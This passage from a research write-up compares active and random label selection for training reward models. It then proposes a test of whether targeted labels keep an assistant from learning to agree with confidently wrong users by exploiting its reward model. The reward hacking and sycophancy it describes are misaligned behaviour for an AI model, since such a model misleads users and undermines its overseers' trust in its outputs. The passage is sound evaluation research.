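Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate. Random choice had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random choice.

Its most promising result is the stability of Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task with active selection. The spread in the first row suggests that one of the three random runs lost nearly 30 points while the other two hardly changed. But if only one run in six collapsed, it would fall in the random group half the time by chance. Some other harmlessness results also favor active selection, but the benefit was not reliable on general instructions, where active selection also had severe collapses. Across the 27 combinations, average accuracy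 fell by more than 9 points in six with random selection and in three with active selection.

If the stabilizing effect is real, it could come from either the preference for clear pairs or the preference for uncertain prompts, because the study tested only the two together. Its accuracy benchmarks can detect a policy that has stopped answering properly, but they could miss one that keeps its general ability while learning to flatter users or pad its answers.

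### The missing behavioural test

None of these language-model experiments tests whether targeted labels stop a policy from acting on a misleading cue. Chen and colleagues tested this with agents in small grid tasks, and a similar test could be run on an assistant. In the training comparisons, the better answer might agree with the user's stated opinion 95% of the time, so a reward model could do well by rewarding agreement. The test prompts would come from users who are confidently wrong, and people would count how often the trained assistant agreed with those users.

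Researchers would train reward models on random labels, labels chosen by disagreement, and labels chosen for their relevance to the policy, stopping each at the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons. They would then train several new policies on each reward model and measure the rate of false agreement at several distances from the starting model. If they measured at only one distance, a reward model might look safe only because policy training stopped before the policy began to exploit it.

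The candidate pool would need to include some users who are wrong, and people who know the correct answers should supply the labels. A second version could leave wrong users out at first and let the policy's outputs change the pool. This would show whether repeated targeting finds the problem before the policy learns to exploit it.
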